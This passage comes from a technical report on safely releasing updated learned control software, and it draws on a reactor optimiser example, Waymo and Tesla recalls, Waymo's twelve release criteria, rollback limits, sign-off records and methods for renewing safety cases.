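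The expected numbers come from the plant's records and the earlier examples. For instance, thirty disturbances of at least 12 °C in ten years would give an expected 0.25 peaks above 194 °C per month. The last signal has two limits because a sharp fall in refusals may mean that operators have stopped checking. Even if nothing is wrong, there is about a 7 percent chance that one of the last four signals will halt the release. That risk seems acceptable, since a false alarm would mean only a few days on the conventional controller.

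A month without trips is weak evidence that the update hasn't raised the demand rate. If the rate had risen to 3 a year, there would still be a 78 percent chance of no trip in the first month. Quiet weeks in winter are also no evidence of how the new version will perform on hot days, when the cooling water is warm. Herd and colleagues count each observation as evidence only for the situations in which it may have occurred. The reactor's engineers could do the same and keep the 185 °C cap for hot days until they have watched the new version run on some.

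Waymo's trouble with school buses shows the value and limits of such signals. Its robotaxis have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature was already in place when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, some cars calculated that they were blocking the school bus they had stopped for and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

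Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September, before the first known case on 22 September, so the gradual rollout had not revealed the problem. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November. No collision had occurred, so waiting for one would have left the faulty version running. But more than five weeks passed between the first known case and the decision.

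Monitoring has to continue after a fix as well. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, was investigating whether the 2025 fix had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

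### When rollback doesn't help

Tesla could easily return to the earlier version because it was recent and little around it had changed. Rollback fails in several common situations, though engineers often treat it as a general safety net. These failures are separate from the small losses that the robot study's rollback did not detect.

Operating conditions may have changed since the update. If the reactor has switched to a new catalyst, the old optimiser has never run with the faster reaction, and its good record comes only from operation with the previous catalyst.

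Other parts of the system may depend on the new version. If technicians smoothed the temperature signal for the new optimiser and then restore only the old model, the old model will receive a signal delayed by the smoothing, and the reactor can peak 2 °C higher than before. A rollback therefore has to restore the whole matching set, including settings, signal processing and safeguard versions. The engineers should rehearse and time the rollback before release.

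The old version may also contain the defect. In spring 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers its freeway-capable system back to March 2022, so there was no obvious earlier version to return to. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on "rolling stops" covers a function introduced in October 2020. In January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the function in new releases, because going back to a version without it would have lost 15 months of other changes.

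When neither version is safe, the owner can restrict what the system does. Waymo limited freeway driving after its cars missed ramp closures in Phoenix in April 2026, with the limits to last until it had better ways to recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction near San Francisco, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. In a separate recall over flooded roads, NHTSA recorded tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim remedy while Waymo developed the final one.

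An owner who lifts a restriction should be able to point to tests of the situations that led to it. The Straits Times reported that Waymo had halted freeway driving again in November, after California barred its cars from freeways over further incidents in construction zones, though the causes may differ from those in spring. The equivalent restriction at the reactor is to run on the conventional controller.

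### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides that a release is ready. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the remedies |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what effect |
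| Verification and validation | Which requirements have not passed their checks, and the resulting risk |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver when others cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and in service |
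| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations likely to injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether someone has approved and is resolving each remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Monitoring in service and the ability to suspend it |

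The owner of each method writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins. When it approves a release, it also approves which driving conditions to include, how fast to roll out, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles among cities. Separate reviews check whether the company's operations and incident response can support the new version.

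The reactor's engineers reject a version that misses any limit, whereas Waymo weighs the twelve criteria together. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked whole deployments. This flexibility keeps bad luck from blocking too many good releases. If each criterion independently had a 5 percent chance of failing a good release, twelve strict gates would reject 46 percent of good releases. But weighing the criteria together also makes it easier to excuse an inconvenient result. A company that does so should record a reason for every missed target and keep the limits on the last remaining barriers strict.

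The paper does not give the targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not how well a release must perform. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies this analysis to safety-relevant software updates. The August 2025 release presumably went through it, but the school-bus fault still reached public roads. The criteria make a useful checklist, but Favarò and colleagues warn that they are not sufficient on their own.

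### The record and the signature

The record lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. For the reactor, it might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Optimiser version 4 replaces version 3, with one move every ten minutes and heating of at most 2 °C a minute; file fingerprints attached |
| Affected assumptions | Overshoot, usual temperature, time before the trip, requests per shift |
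| Re-verified safeguards | For each of the five: the test, the date, the measured result and the tester |
| Accepted gaps | No laboratory data on heat release near 188 °C, so the usual temperature stays at 182 °C |
| Temporary bypasses | Low-flow alarm off during sensor work until 6 pm on 14 March; the shift manager restores it |
| Signature | Name, role, evidence read and conditions attached |

Anyone who accepts a gap should impose a restriction or explain why none is necessary. A temporary bypass needs an end date and an owner, because a plant can run normally for months with a safeguard switched off. Where possible, the bypass should expire automatically. A few machines may remain uncorrected after the rest have been fixed. In the first version of its recall report on disabled braking, filed on 29 October, Tesla wrote that 17 cars still lacked the corrected software. A list of uncorrected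 machines should identify each one and the safeguards it is running without.

The person who signs off on the update should not have built it, and their bonus should not depend on its release. They also need the authority to refuse, access to the raw results and enough knowledge of the plant to question them. Independence and knowledge conflict, since the people who know the optimiser best usually work on it. Waymo divides the work. Safety experts who did not develop its methods write the safety case, the methods' owners check that it describes them accurately, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

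This arrangement separates the reviewers from the project but not from the company, which gains if the release goes ahead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases before approval in critical settings. An external signature is worth the delay when a change could kill people outside the plant, but an engineer from another department who reports to different management is probably enough for routine retraining. An assessor can learn a lot by asking when the signer last refused a release or attached a condition to one.

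### Renewing the safety case

The update also leaves parts of the safety case out of date. Rewriting the whole case after every retraining would be so expensive that plants would retrain too rarely or skip the rewrite. Recent proposals try to renew only the affected parts, building on the change analysis described earlier.

Picardi and colleagues at the University of York call their approach **transfer assurance**. It starts from AMLAS, a six-stage method for arguing that a learned component is safe. When a monitor signals a change, people assess its effect on the safety case and decide whether to restrict the system or retrain the model. If they retrain, they try to reduce the later work, for example by keeping most of a neural network's layers fixed and training only the rest. They then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS.

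After an update that retrains a few layers, evidence about the old training data can remain valid, but most evidence about the model's behaviour can't, because the retraining can change any output. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn in increments.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable outline for the safety argument. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four arguments support this claim: the update followed a change-control procedure, the new version shows no statistically significant decline, safety indicators stay within limits set in advance, and an audit trail confirms that someone approved the revised safety case.

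The comparison between versions is the weakest of the four, because a small test can easily miss a real decline. Suppose the old optimiser fails 20 of 200 simulated disturbances and the new one fails 28 of another 200. That is 40 percent more failures, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the difference would not be significant in a standard test. The engineers should instead set the largest decline they can accept and require evidence that the true decline is smaller. The paper uses this stricter comparison in its case study, which concerns software for evaluating tenders and follows a different pattern.

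*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) links the safety case to **formal verification**, which uses mathematics to check every behaviour a model of the system allows. Each claim in the safety case is labelled with the conditions to monitor and the effort needed to renew its evidence. After an update, engineers gather the changes, logs and incident reports, then classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. A plan states whether to repair a claim by proof, simulation or manual review.

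So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage. Their software rewrites part of the argument when one verification tool's results change, but people still link the other tool's results by hand. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, with a simple controller that slows it at one radiation level and stops it at a higher one. Such rules are much better suited to formal proof than a large neural network is.

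| | Transfer assurance | Continuous-evolution pattern | Continuous assurance with formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a renewal | A monitor or a developer's wish to change the model | Any update | An update or a persistent alert |
| What it reuses | Evidence about unchanged data and parts of the model | The structure of the argument | Claims still classed as valid |
| Main weakness | No worked-out method for partial assurance | A small test can hide a decline | The stages for operation and updates are only a proposal |
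| Best use at the reactor | Choosing what to monitor | Organising the renewed case | Proving the logic that switches to the conventional controller |

The approaches fit together reasonably well, and a plant doesn't have to choose one.

### Questions for an outside assessor

An assessor should ask for the evidence before hearing the explanation. Comparing dates is often the quickest check, since a test older than the update can't have covered it.

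| Question | Evidence that answers it | Usual sign that someone skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the new version behave differently? | Both versions' results on the same cases | The description gives only a version number |
| Which safeguards relied on the old behaviour? | Assumptions with numbers, each marked broken, possibly broken or intact | "Safeguards unaffected", because nobody edited them |
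| Why did the change get this much scrutiny? | A grade based on the possible harm and the last full review | The grade follows the size of the edit |
| Did the change need outside approval? | Written reasoning, dated before release | "Minor change" without a reason |
| Is the interlock independent, and how often will it act? | Checks on the real equipment and a new estimate of demands | Only drawings and the old pfd |
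| Do the action constraints still leave a margin? | Overshoot and delays measured with the new version | The old limit with no new measurement |
| Does the degraded mode work from the new operating point? | Timed handovers in both directions | The last handover test is older than the update |
| Does the termination path reach a safe state? | The time from sensor to final safe state | "Passed", with no time recorded |
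| Can people still catch a wrong proposal? | Results with planted errors, and requests per shift | Only training attendance lists |
| Did each safeguard act on true inputs and let the system work? | Both results for each safeguard | Only a count of violations |
| What would have halted the release? | Signals and limits dated before installation | Someone raised a limit after the first alarm |
| Could the owner go back? | A timed rehearsal with the full matching set | A backup file that nobody has loaded |
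| What remains open? | Gaps and bypasses with owners and end dates | No gaps listed, or an expired bypass still in place |
| Could the signer have refused? | Their line of management and past refusals or conditions | The project manager signed, or signed before the final results |
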